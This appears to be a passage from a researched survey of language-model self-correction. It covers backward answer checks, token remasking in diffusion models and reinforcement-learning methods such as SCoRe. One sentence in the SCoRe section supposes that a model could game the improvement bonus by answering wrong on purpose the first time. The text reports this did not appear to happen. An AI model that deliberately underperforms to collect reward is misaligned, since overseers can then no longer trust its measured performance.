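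Voting is also less useful for satisfiability, because a formula can have many solutions and valid answers may not match. An alternative is to sample several answers and have a program check each one. For a rough estimate of how well that would work, take Stav and colleagues' finding that Mistral Large failed on 65.4% of formulas at its first attempt. If a second, independent attempt had the same chance of success on each formula as the first, at most 1 − 0.654², or 57.2%, of the formulas would have a valid answer after two attempts. The true figure would be lower, because some formulas are harder than others and the model would fail on those repeatedly.

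Mistral Large reached 65.0% with one answer and one revision, a larger gain than a second try could provide even with a perfect checker. For Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite, a second try with a perfect checker could reach at most 94.1%, 95.4% and 84.5%, slightly above what they achieved, so their gains could in principle come from trying again. This comparison is based on calls, not tokens, and a clause-by-clause check may take far more text than a first answer.

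### Why the results differ between tasks

Satisfiability problems suit self-correction because an unsatisfied clause shows exactly where a proposed solution fails. A question about where to find a snake has no comparable check. To check the answer "field", the model has to compare the options again using the same knowledge and the same sense of what is plausible, and a suggestive prompt can change its choice.

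But an easy check helps only if the model carries it out properly. Kamoi and colleagues list graph colouring among the tasks on which self-correction had failed by 2024. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Checking a solution only requires comparing each connected pair, which is about as simple as checking clauses. The models in the 2026 study may have been better at following such a procedure, or the explicit instructions to check every clause may have helped. No experiment covered here tests which explanation is right.

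The number of possible answers also affects whether revision helps. On a yes/no test such as BoolQ, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so revision raises the score only if more than half of the changed answers were originally wrong. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and chooses which answers to change at random, only a fifth of the changed answers will have been wrong. On open-ended questions, many changes replace one wrong answer with another and don't affect the score.

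The gain from self-correction also depends on starting accuracy, as the break-even condition in the previous section implies. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and corrupted right ones with Chain-of-Verification. On GPQA, it corrected 31.6% of wrong answers and corrupted 8.1% of right ones. Both rates were better on HotpotQA, at 52.1% and 6.7%. But Sonnet's starting accuracy was 32.3% on GPQA and 88.3% on HotpotQA, so these rates imply a gain of about 19 percentage points on GPQA and only 0.2 on HotpotQA.

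## Checking an answer by hiding part of the question

Most questions, unlike satisfiability problems, don't come with an easy way to check an answer. One way to create a check is to have a program hide a number or fact in the question, add the candidate answer as if it were true, and ask the model for the missing piece. If the model recovers it, the answer probably fits the question. Nobody has to supply a label, because the missing piece comes from the question itself. This resembles masked prediction, but the weights stay fixed and the result is used only to judge the answer.

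### A worked example

A shop has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It now has 23 − 20 + 6 = 9. We can check this answer by hiding the 23 and calling it x. If the shop ends up with 9 apples, then x − 20 + 6 = 9, so x = 23. This matches the question, so 9 passes. A candidate answer of 27 would give x = 41, so it fails.

Now suppose the model overlooks the purchase and answers 3. If it overlooks the purchase again during the check, it solves x − 20 = 3, recovers 23 and accepts the wrong answer. The check only tests whether the answer agrees with the model's reading of the question, so it can't expose a misreading that the model repeats.

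Hiding each number in turn gives more information. When the 6 is hidden, the model has to work out the size of the purchase, so it can hardly overlook that number. The table shows what the model would recover in each case.

| Candidate answer and reading | 23 hidden | 20 hidden | 6 hidden | Correct recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, question read correctly | 23 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 27, question read correctly | 41 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
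| 3, purchase overlooked | 23 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 9, purchase overlooked | 29 | 14 | 6 | 1 |

A model that always overlooks the purchase would still prefer 3 to 9, by two recoveries to one. Some errors pass the check no matter which number is hidden. In the earlier gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and got 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 2 = $18. If it made the same mistake when working backwards from $18, it would correctly recover the number of guests, the price, the bags per guest or the share of absentees.

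### Ranking candidates

Weng, Zhu and colleagues introduced this kind of check for language models in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022). Their method, Self-Verification, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question five times, with its reasoning.
2. It rewrites the question and each candidate answer as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
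3. A program hides the numbers in the question one at a time, and the model tries to recover each one from the statement and the rest of the question. It makes ten attempts.
4. The program returns the candidate with the most correct recoveries.

The score for a candidate y is

Score(y) = Σ_p Σ_r 1[M_p(X − f_r + f_y) = f_r]

where X is the question, f_r is the hidden condition, f_y is the statement containing the answer, and M_p is the model's p-th attempt. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

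The right answer can get the highest score even when most of the first answers are wrong. Suppose the model overlooks the apple purchase 60% of the time, both when it answers and when it checks with the 23 or the 20 hidden, and makes no other mistakes. A vote among the first answers would usually choose 3. But with ten attempts per hidden number, 9 would score 18 on average and 3 would score 12, because the model always recovers a hidden 6 when given 9 and never when given 3. If the model overlooked the purchase more than 75% of the time, 3 would score higher on average.

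On GSM8K, Self-Verification raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% with ordinary step-by-step answers to 65.1%, but it used far more computation. When Weng and colleagues used the check to choose between the two leading answers from a vote, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The older code-davinci-001 gained less than 0.1 points from the check without voting, probably because it wasn't good enough at solving the reversed problems.

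The check was informative but far from reliable. On the 601 GSM8K problems where the candidates included one right answer and at least one wrong one, it picked the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice.

### Combining the check with votes

Self-Verification discards the number of times the model gave each answer. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) used those counts in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*. They also dropped the rewriting step, which sometimes introduced mistakes, and instead added a sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x.

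Let P_F(A) be the share of first answers equal to A, and let Z_A be the number of times the model recovers a hidden number when given A. The backward probability is A's share of all the correct recoveries:

P_B(A) = Z_A / Σ Z

A tiny constant added to each count prevents division by zero. The combined probability is

P(A) ∝ P_F(A)^α × P_B(A)^(1−α)

With α = 1 this is an ordinary vote, and with α = 0 only the backward check counts. Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.5, which weights the two equally, and found that accuracy changed little over a wide range of values of α.

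In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69 and the model has to find the smallest. It answered 21, which is correct, in 16 of 40 attempts and 23 in the other 24. The program then hid the 69 and had the model work it out from each answer. The model recovered 69 in all ten attempts when given 21, but got 75 every time when given 23, since 23 + 25 + 27 = 75. The combined score is √(0.4 × 1), or 0.63, for 21 and almost zero for 23, so the program chose 21 even though the model had answered 23 more often. But if the model had also mistaken the smallest number for the middle one during the check, it would have calculated 3 × 23 = 69 and accepted the wrong answer.

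The researchers compared the methods on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, with the better of their two prompts.

| Model | Vote | Self-Verification | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 91.9 |

Self-Verification did worse than voting on average for all three models, so these results did not reproduce the small gain over voting that Weng and colleagues found. The combined method did better than voting, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4. It also takes many runs. For the apples question with two candidate answers, the model would need ten runs to answer and 48 to check, because it makes eight attempts for each hidden number and candidate. Using those runs for extra votes would not necessarily have been better, since the accuracy of voting levelled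 off as the number of samples grew.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, voting failed on 505 problems. In 294 of these, at least one sampled answer was right, and forward-backward reasoning reduced those failures to 240. It could not help with the other 211 because, like voting, it only chooses among existing answers.

### Revising the answers that fail

*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a failed check to prompt a new answer. The method hides one important condition of the question, and if the model doesn't recover it, the program adds the answer to a list of possibly wrong answers. The model tries the question again with a hint that the answer is "likely not in" that list. The loop ends when an answer passes the check, when the model gives the same answer twice in a row, or after three rounds.

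The method can also check facts. To check whether Paris Berelc plays Skylar in the series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*, the program hides "Skylar" and prompts the model for the character Berelc plays. The model answers "Skylar Storm". This isn't an exact match, so the model must also judge whether the two names are compatible. For numbers, the program only has to compare two values.

The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores in per cent, and separates experiments that used web search to produce the first answer from those that didn't. The last four rows are tests of factual knowledge, scored by exact match.

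| Test | Single answer | General critique | Key-condition check | Web search | Web search and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.1 | 87.1 | – | – |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.9 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 48.5 |
| TriviaQA | 69.2 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| WebQuestions | 38.2 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 45.2 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 |

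The check improved results on every test, even without outside documents. Adding web search to it gave a large further gain only on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues also report that the method beat a vote over three answers on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA while using fewer tokens.

The check also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than a general critique did. On GSM8K it did this in 2.5% of cases, compared with 9.1% for the critique, and it corrected wrong answers in 8.2%, compared with 7.6%. If these are percentages of all problems, the check raised accuracy by 5.7 points, less than the 8.5 in the table, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

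GPT-4's reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.6% with the check, but this comparison is doubtful. The scores for a single answer and for a general critique, on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4 on 200 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 200 gives 97.6%, so the check was probably tested on a different set of questions.

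The method hides the same condition in every round, so if the first check misses an error because of which condition is hidden, later checks will miss it too. A correct answer can also fail the check if the model makes a mistake in the reversed problem, and the hint then steers the model away from that answer.

### Questions that don't work backwards

Some conditions in a question don't affect its answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. Her weekend pay is 13 × (10 + 3) = $169 however long she works on Friday, so the model can't recover the 9 from the answer. This matters less when a program ranks candidate answers by total recoveries, because an irrelevant number is equally hard to recover for all of them. It matters more when one failed recovery is enough to reject an answer, so Wu and colleagues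 take the number to hide from a sentence that closely resembles the final question, using a separate model to measure the resemblance.

In other cases the condition matters, but many values would give the same answer. If the question is whether 23 is more than 20, the answer "yes" also fits 24 or 500. Jiang and colleagues met this problem in a task where the model joins the last letters of four words. "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" gives "yajo", but the letter "a" can't identify the name Erika. They gave the model a choice between "Erika" and the meaningless "Dqhjz", whose last letter doesn't fit. This made the check possible, but they had to design the choice for that task. The combined method scored 82.4% on this task, compared with 81.2% for voting.

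Reconstructing the whole question is harder still. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a box with 3 red and 5 blue balls. The question can't be worked out from the total, 8, because that could also be the answer to 10 − 2 or the atomic number of oxygen. The method therefore divides the input into a known part and an unknown part, and reconstructs only the unknown part from the answer and the known part. Given the 3 red balls and the total of 8, the model can recover the 5 blue ones. Using this check to choose among answers raised performance by 9.3 points without any training. *DuPO* also uses the result as a reward in training, which does change the weights.

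*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) reconstructs the whole question from the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The method samples five solutions and takes a vote. If no answer has a majority, a separate model writes a question to fit each solution, and the method chooses the solution whose question is most similar to the original. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 35.8% with voting to 39.2%, but a 3-billion-parameter version gained only 0.3 points. Kim and Yoon tested only small models, and they had to train the question-writing model because the small models were poor at writing questions from their own solutions. A wrong solution that repeats most of the original wording might also score well.

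*LEDOM* (2025) trains a second language model to predict text from right to left and uses it to calculate how probable the original question is, given the response. This avoids writing a new question. In theory, invented steps make the original question harder to reconstruct. Both methods need a second trained model, so neither is intrinsic self-correction.

Open-ended tasks are also harder to check this way because several reconstructions can be equally good. In an example from She and colleagues, a model translates a correct German version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" back into English with "fast" instead of "quick". Comparing this with the original wrongly counts against the German version. Essays and advice are even less suitable, since you can't work out the exact instructions from a good essay. Wu and colleagues limit their claims to short questions, averaging 52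 words, with numbers or names as answers.

### Backward checks and reasoning models

Reasoning models often check answers in this way without a special prompt. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) both classify the steps in a model's reasoning and count plugging a result back into the problem as verification. *SIFT* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes rereads the problem as it reasons, which could help it notice an overlooked purchase.

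A backward check still depends on whether the model can solve the reversed problem. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by hiding a number in existing problems, supplying the correct answer and asking for the hidden number. Another model rewrote each problem in natural language and removed those without a unique solution. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.6% on the original GSM8K problems and 96.5% on the reversed ones. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its score fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. A check that used one attempt at each reversed AIME problem would therefore have rejected the right answer more than 60% of the time.

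Reversed problems can be easier for a model than the originals. On AIME 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 16.4% on the originals and 43.6% on the reversed versions, although Zhao and colleagues caution that such jumps partly reflect small tests and low starting scores. A backward check is most promising when the model is better at the reversed problem.

The wording of the check also matters. Sometimes a model repeated the answer it had been given instead of finding the hidden number. Across all the models, this happened in 1.4% of responses to the rewritten GSM8K problems, and in 5.7% when the program kept the original question and added a request for the hidden number, much as Jiang and colleagues' template does.

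Newer methods test the answer directly against the problem's conditions instead of hiding a number. In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a short program to do this. For a quadratic equation, the program substitutes the answer for x and checks that the result is zero. In the basic version, the model works through the program's steps itself, so it can still miscalculate.

Even a correct substitution may not reveal that an answer is incomplete. If a question asks for every solution of x² = 9, the answer 3 satisfies the equation but leaves out −3. *BiVerify* adds a forward check, which follows the reasoning in order to see whether the solution is complete. An answer must pass both checks, and if it is revised, it must pass both again. *BiVerify* tested the method on 170 competition problems with DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, some of them in thinking mode. Average accuracy was 13.5 points higher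 than with the best existing method in the comparison, and using both checks worked better than using either one alone. The method is not purely intrinsic self-correction, because outside software does the algebra and tests the constraints.

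## Revising tokens in masked diffusion language models

The models described so far generate text from left to right, so they have to regenerate a finished answer to change one word of it. A masked diffusion language model fills in blanks in any order, so in principle it could replace a single word while still generating the rest. The standard version never changes a position it has already filled, but researchers have found several ways to make such changes possible, some of which need no retraining.

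### Learning to fill in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by masked prediction, like BERT, but the share of hidden tokens varies. The training program picks a masking level t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t, so the model practises on everything from almost complete passages to almost blank ones. Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, give the loss in a general form. With the standard schedule described in *BackPlay* (2026), it becomes

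L(θ) = E_t [ (1/t) Σ_{i∈A} −log p_θ(xᵢ | x̄) ]

The sum is BERT's loss, and E_t is the average over masking levels and random choices of what to hide. The factor 1/t gives each level about the same total weight. In a ten-token passage, a level of 0.8 hides about eight tokens with a weight of 1.25 each, and a level of 0.2 hides about two with a weight of 5 each, so the weights add up to about ten in both cases.

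To generate text, the model starts with the user's prompt followed by a row of blanks. It predicts a token for every blank, and a program keeps some of the predictions, often the most probable ones. The model then reads the partly filled text and predicts the remaining blanks again. Suppose a user asks for a proverb about getting up early, and the program keeps two tokens per step:

| Step | Predictions for the blanks | Text after the step |
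|---|---|---|
| Start | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The, early, bird, catches, catches, worm | The □ bird □ □ □ |
| 2 | early, catches, the, worm | The early bird □ □ worm |
| 3 | catches, the | The early bird catches the worm |

The repeated "catches" in the first step did no harm because the program didn't keep it. A left-to-right model would have needed six steps for these six words. Keeping more tokens per step makes generation faster but increases the risk of keeping a mistake.

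### Why a mistake stays in the text

Some mistakes arise because the model predicts each blank without knowing what will go into the others. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could begin "She sells" or "They sell". Suppose the model gives "She sells" a probability of 40%, and "They sell" and "We sell" 30% each. The most probable first word is "She", at 40%, but the most probable second word is "sell", at 60%. If the program fills both blanks at once with the most probable words, it writes "She sell", which is not one of the three options.

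The standard program only fills blanks, so "She sell" stays, and the model has to fit the rest of the sentence around it. Running the model again on the visible words doesn't help much. During training, every visible word came from the original text and the loss covered only the hidden ones, so the model never learned to replace a visible word. When Schiff and colleagues let a standard model overwrite its visible tokens, it failed to correct its errors.

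A left-to-right model can't erase a token either, but it is much less likely to make this mistake because it reads "She" before it chooses the verb. It can also write a correction after an error, as reasoning models do in a long chain of thought. A diffusion model may have already filled the positions after the error, leaving no room for a correction.

### Masking the least certain tokens again

The simplest repair is to turn doubtful tokens back into blanks. Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Predict*, used it for translation at Facebook before masked diffusion models became common. Their model first predicts the whole translation at once. At each later step, the program masks the tokens that had the lowest probability when the model predicted them, and the model fills them in again. The number of masked tokens at step t is

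n = N × (T − t)/T

where N is the length of the translation, T is the total number of steps, and t starts at 0. For 12 tokens and three steps, the program masks 12, then 8, then 4.

In one example, the German source reports that French combat troops completed their withdrawal on 20 November. The model's first translation contained "the French combat completed completed on 20 November". In the second step, the model kept only "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, and corrected the faulty phrase to "French combat troops was completed". In the third step, it changed "departure" to "withdrawal" and "20 November" to "November 20th". A token kept in one step can therefore still change in the next.

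This method requires no training beyond ordinary masked prediction. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 18.1 with one step to 22.9 with two, 25.9 with four and 27.0 with ten. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 27.7. The share of repeated tokens fell from 16.7% with one step to 1.1% with four, which suggests that much of the early gain came from removing clashes between tokens.

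However, Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained the Mask-Predict model on translations generated by a left-to-right model. When they trained it on the original human translations instead, its ten-step score was only 24.6.

### Remasking at random

Wang and colleagues brought remasking to modern diffusion models with a sampler called ReMDM, which also works with existing weights. At each step, a visible token has a small probability σ of becoming a blank again. In their main text experiments with 1,024 or more steps, σ was at most 2% and was the same for every visible token, so the sampler picked tokens to blank at random.

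This works because the model can use most of the text when it refills each blank. It first fills 90% of the positions, then spends half of its steps erasing and refilling tokens at that level before it completes the text. With 1,024 steps, it erases each position about nine times on average. It will probably replace a bad token with a better one, and will probably either restore a good token or replace it with another good one.

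Another version of ReMDM makes low-probability tokens more likely to become blanks. It multiplies σ by a weight proportional to e^(−ψ), where ψ is the probability the model gave the token when it filled the position. A token with a probability of 0.3 is about 1.8 times (e^0.6) as likely to be erased as one with a probability of 0.9. The preference is mild, since even a token with a probability near 0 is only about 2.7 times as likely to be erased as one with a probability near 1.

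MAUVE measures the quality of a collection of generated texts by comparing it with human writing, and its maximum score is 1. With 4,096 steps, ReMDM scored 0.656, and the same model without remasking scored 0.035. A left-to-right model with the same architecture scored 0.760.

They didn't rely on perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is to another language model (lower is supposed to be better), because remasking can lower it without improving the text. One setting produced endless repetitions of "love" with a perplexity of 1.5, far below the 14.8 of human text.

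The gains were much smaller on tasks with right answers. Wang and colleagues applied ReMDM to LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA's score on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they measured how much closer its answers were to correct answers than to plausible wrong ones, and this gap grew from 27.1 to 29.5 points.

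Schiff and colleagues found that ReMDM raised LLaDA's scores on two mathematics tests by about half a point each but lowered its scores on two programming tests. On HumanEval, one of the programming tests, LLaDA solved 72 of 164 problems with ReMDM and 75 without it.

### Learning which tokens to redo

Instead of relying on chance, a model can learn to score its own tokens. PRISM, a method from 2025, adds a small module for this to an existing diffusion model. As *NAVIRA* (2026) explains, the ideal score for the token yᵢ is

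gᵢ(y) = p(xᵢ = yᵢ | y with position i masked)

The score is the probability that the token is right, given only the rest of the text. If we hide the second word of "She sell", the model should give "sells" a much higher probability than "sell", so "sell" gets a low score and becomes a candidate for remasking. Computing this directly would take a separate run for each token, whereas the module can score every token at once.

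The module trains on partly filled passages in which each predicted token is labeled as matching the original or not. As with ELECTRA's discriminator, these labels don't show whether a statement is true.

RemeDi, the method in *Don't Settle Too Early* (2026), trains the whole model to detect and remask wrong tokens, then uses reinforcement learning to reward good final results. In Schiff and colleagues' comparison, RemeDi scored 71.3% on HumanEval and 86.3% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% and 83.4% for LLaDA. RemeDi also had more training than LLaDA, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from self-correction.

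### Training on the model's own mistakes

Schiff and colleagues' method, ProSeCo, teaches the model to replace visible tokens directly. Each training step has two rounds:

1. A program hides part of a passage, and the model predicts the hidden tokens as usual.
2. The program puts the model's most probable token in every position. The model reads this completed draft and has to predict the original token at each position, including those that are already right.

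If the original is "She sells sea shells" and the draft is "She sell sea shells", the second round penalises the model for giving "sells" a low probability. The total loss is the sum of the losses from the two rounds.

Every few steps during generation, the program stops filling in masked positions and has the model predict every position of a complete draft again, sometimes several times. The new predictions overwrite the tokens that were already visible. The program doesn't need to identify suspicious tokens first, because a token changes whenever the model predicts a different one.

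The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA's base model on about 400 billion tokens and compared several kinds of training on the same data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP) and two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH).

| Training and generation | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Standard, with ReMDM | 56.1 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 46.2 |
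| Masks and random wrong tokens, with correction | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo, without correction | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo, with correction | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

Training alone raised ProSeCo's score on HumanEval by 11 points, and correction during generation added 3 more. On MBPP, training added only half a point and correction added 12. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own drafts makes it less sensitive to errors in the text.

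Each ProSeCo training step runs the model twice instead of once, but doubling the number of steps in standard training did not close the gap.

The highest scores require extra computation, but correction can also save time. The standard model scores best when it fills one token per step. ProSeCo filled four to eight tokens per step, corrected after every second step, and scored higher than the standard model while running about two to four times faster.

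Schiff and colleagues also compared methods on free text generation, with MAUVE scores for different numbers of steps:

| Method | What selects the tokens | Extra training | 128 steps | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | – | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| ReMDM | Chance | No | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 |
| PRISM | A learned score | Yes | 0.118 | 0.294 | 0.423 | 0.527 |
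| ProSeCo | A changed prediction | Yes | 0.295 | 0.557 | 0.597 | 0.604 |

The step totals include correction steps, so ProSeCo used only 256 of its 1,024 steps to fill blanks. ProSeCo's advantage is largest when there are few steps. ReMDM scored 0.656 with 4,096 steps, which is higher than any score in the table.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that neither of its training objectives improved text generated from scratch by a larger model with 8 billion parameters.

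### Diffusion models released in 2026

In February 2026, Ant Group and several universities released 16-billion- and 100-billion-parameter versions of LLaDA2.1, a model that edits its text as it writes. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule with two thresholds. The decoding program fills a blank when the probability of the best candidate exceeds the first threshold, and replaces a visible token when the probability of a different token exceeds the second. With a second threshold of 0.9, for example, the program would change "sell" to "sells" after "She" if the model gave "sells" a probability of 0.95. The model learned to make these corrections by restoring passages in which random tokens had replaced some of the originals.

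Because the model can edit its draft, developers can lower the first threshold and let it write a rougher draft more quickly. In its fast mode, the larger model produced 5.9 tokens per run, compared with 3.1 for its predecessor, and its average score over 33 benchmarks was almost unchanged at 72.3. A slower mode raised the average to 73.5. LLaDA2.1 also had more training, including reinforcement learning, so editing may not explain all of the difference.

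A more direct test compared the larger model with and without the ability to edit earlier blocks of text after writing later ones. Editing raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 63.3% to 70.0%, or two more problems out of 30.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with random tokens instead of blanks, so it isn't strictly a masked diffusion model. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each step keeps the model's most confident predictions and replaces the other tokens with new random ones. Any token in the current block can change at a later step, but finished blocks are permanent. A block takes about 12 steps on average, and the model produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. It scores lower than Gemma 4, the left-to-right model it was made from.

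Inception released Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model, in October 2026. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model as starting with rough output and refining many tokens at once. The launch announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, reports 1,068 tokens per second and better benchmark results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It does not describe how the model corrects its text or report how much the correction helps.

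### Replace the token or blank it first?

LLaDA2.1 replaces a suspicious token in a single step. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, argues that this makes detecting an error depend on having the right replacement, and that a wrong replacement can distort the model's predictions for the surrounding words. Yao instead proposes masking the token and letting the model fill it in later. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026), however, suggests that remasking may make parallel correction less efficient, and trains a model to change visible tokens directly.

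*Targeted Remasking* points out that remasking the tokens flagged by an error detector beats remasking random tokens, even if the detector is only slightly better than chance. For example, if 5% of all tokens are wrong but 20% of the flagged tokens are, remasking ten random tokens removes half an error on average, while remasking ten flagged tokens removes two.

### Confident errors

A detector based on the model's confidence misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Yao notes that LLaDA2.1's training doesn't prepare it well for these errors, because the model is trained on random tokens but has to correct its own fluent, high-confidence mistakes. Yao proposes training it on errors from its own drafts, much as ProSeCo does.

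The confidence score can also be out of date. Mask-Predict and the confidence-based version of ReMDM both use a token's probability from when the model filled the position, even if the surrounding words have since changed. A method called CORE instead masks parts of the context and looks for tokens whose predictions are sensitive to the change.

DiffusionGemma shows that a model's confidence can be badly misleading. After the first stage of training, with at most 48 steps per block, it often began reasoning sensibly and then repeated the same tokens over and over. Its predictions became very certain inside these loops, which made the program stop early, as if the text were finished. A second stage, which combined reinforcement learning with training to use fewer steps, largely solved the problem.

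A text can also be wrong when its parts agree with each other. Suppose a diffusion model works out Terry's 30-day yogurt bill and writes "15 × $2.50 = $37.50", using 15 where it should use 30. If the program blanks the total, the model multiplies the same numbers and gets $37.50 again. If it blanks the 15, the rest of the equation still implies 15. A score like PRISM's could therefore be high for both numbers. To correct the error, the program would have to blank both at once, or the model would have to rely on the "30 days" in the question over its own equation.

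Larger corrections of this kind seem to be rare in text. *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* reports mostly small, local changes in text tasks. In Sudoku, where many cells may need to change, the model still made a series of local updates, and a record of its earlier attempts helped it avoid repeating wrong predictions.

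## Correction during reasoning in models trained for it

Developers can train a left-to-right model to correct its mistakes more often and more accurately. After training, it corrects them without further weight updates, either when a user asks for a second attempt or unprompted within one long response.

### Training on corrected answers

The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good output. Each example contains a problem, a wrong answer, an instruction to fix any error, and a right answer. Training raises the probability of the right answer given everything before it.

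In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested two versions of this method using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition problems. In the first version, called STaR, the model attempted each problem twice, and a program kept only the cases where a wrong answer became right. In the second, a program paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

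The table shows the results in per cent, along with those of SCoRe, the researchers' own method. The paper gives corrections and corruptions as shares of all problems, so the rates c and γ here are calculated from its figures.

| Training | First answer | After revision | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
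| Pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pairs, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Supervised training mostly made models less likely to change right answers to wrong ones, and did little to help them correct wrong answers. STaR didn't reduce this damage, probably because every first answer in its training examples was wrong. Adding examples in which both answers were right to the paired training data stopped the model from correcting or corrupting any answers. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unedited, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

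The other problem is that the wrong answers in the examples came from the model before training, and the model's mistakes change as its weights do. During training on pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own current answers. In a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 47.3% of another model's faulty programs before training on pairs and 59.8% after. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

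### A reward for improving between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, so the model always practises on its current mistakes. But training can still collapse, because the model can score well on the training problems either by learning to fix its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow.

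SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises first answers that drift from the original model's. The model therefore keeps making its usual mistakes and practises changing them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

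R = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. The table uses α = 2 as an illustration.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns the lowest reward. Correcting a wrong first answer also earns more than answering correctly both times, so in principle the model could gain by getting its first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

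Revision raised SCoRe's accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers, and 7.4 of those points came from better first answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers did slightly better than SCoRe on first answers, at 61.8%, but revision lowered its accuracy to 59.4%. SCoRe's final answers were therefore 2.6 points more accurate than that model's first answers, but they required a second attempt.

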